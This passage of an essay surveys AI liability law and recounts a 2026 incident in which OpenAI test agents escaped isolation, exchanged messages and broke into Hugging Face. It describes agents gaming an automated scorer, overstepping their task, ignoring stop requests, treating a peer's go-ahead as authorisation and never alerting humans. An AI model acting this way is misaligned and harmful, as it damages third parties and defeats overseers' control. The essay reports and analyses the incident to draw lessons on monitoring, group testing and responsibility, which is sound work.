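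California has put part of the tribunal's reasoning into a statute. Since January 2026, under AB 316, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This does not make them automatically liable, because they can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was also at fault.

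The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A manufacturer is liable if a defective product causes death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it.

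The directive protects only individuals and does not cover purely financial losses, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty prescription program but not Moffatt, who lost only money. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over an AI provider's or user's fault, partly by letting courts presume that the fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's own law.

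The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a more general approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so they are hard to apply to a program that may have no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would judge AI systems by objective standards, such as whether their behaviour was reasonable, and place liability on the people and companies that design, deploy and use them. They compare this to an employer's liability for its employees. Without such liability, a company could escape its duties by replacing a person with a program.

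This avoids long arguments about whether a language model "meant" to mislead anyone. It does not settle how to divide liability among a developer, a deployer and a user who influenced the same decision. A court would still have to determine which of them set the relevant limit.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, AI agents escaped from their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human told them to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

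The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages came from this group. The agents had worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

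METR used an AI system to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. It classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, although it also describes their attempts to understand the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped an agent that wanted to know how the test was marked.

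Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. The agents could therefore represent an objection, but it made little difference to what most of them did.

The agents were also poor judges of when to stop. Further work on an impossible task is pointless, so a program that allocated its effort well would report the problem and finish. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. The company had given them very large reasoning budgets and, by its own account, no safe way to quit an impossible task. It now trains models to identify broken tasks and stop.

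OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, which is a reasonable aim. But it also did not run the monitors it uses in many other settings to read its models' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitors that only alert staff don't have to make a model look less capable, so the purpose of the test is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

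There had also been warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced an alert from a security tool to a test of the same kind, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the company found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood why the messages mattered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

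On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and seeking penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found,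 and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the route the agents took, because it had tested the isolated environment and they escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. But after the events of May and June, it could have predicted that similar agents in a similar test would try to get out again. On the published facts, that favours California's account of foreseeability, though the court still has to decide whether the company's conduct breaks the particular laws the state relies on.

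AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence if Hugging Face sued for its losses. It is less clear how AB 316 applies to a suit by the state, because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff. Criminal law may leave a larger gap. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

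In Jiang and Naumov's terms, there is no responsibility gap at the level of the company, because OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, whatever the agents did, by not resuming the tests. Picking out one responsible employee is much harder, because different people had different pieces of the information. Those who designed the company's procedures are the best candidates for second-order responsibility, since they could have made it somebody's job to combine that information. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

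### Cheating that spreads between agents

It is also unclear whether the break-in was the work of 700 separate agents or of a group. No single agent could have prevented it by refusing, because hundreds of others were doing the same work. Some agents handed out tasks, and others waited for permission or vetoed a proposal. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. But the agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop, so they were less organised than a well-run company.

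Still, when METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, it found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. OpenAI lists four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident, one of which is that agents adopted one another's goals. Neither investigation compared these agents with similar ones working alone during the same tests, so the 90 per cent figure does not show how much the messages influenced them. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and might have cheated even without the messages.

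A low rate of cheating among isolated agents is not very reassuring if cheating can spread. Suppose each of 300 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of cheating without seeing another agent cheat. The chance that none of them will is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so at least one will very probably start, and others may then follow.

The incident does not show that the agents formed a group that could itself be responsible. The ferry company had a shared procedure for making decisions, since its managers voted, but a habit can spread through a crowd that has none. Still, one agent dropped its objection when another told it to go ahead, which shows that an agent's conduct can depend on the agents around it. A test of one agent's preferences or honesty may therefore be a poor guide to how hundreds of copies will behave together.

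Blaming the group as a whole would also have a practical drawback. Jiang and Naumov warn that group responsibility can turn into a "circle of blame" in which each member blames the others. With AI agents, a person or company outside the circle has usually decided how many agents to run, whether they could communicate and who would watch them. These decisions limit the agents, as a reasoning budget or a permission does. Whoever makes them should test the agents together before relying on them.
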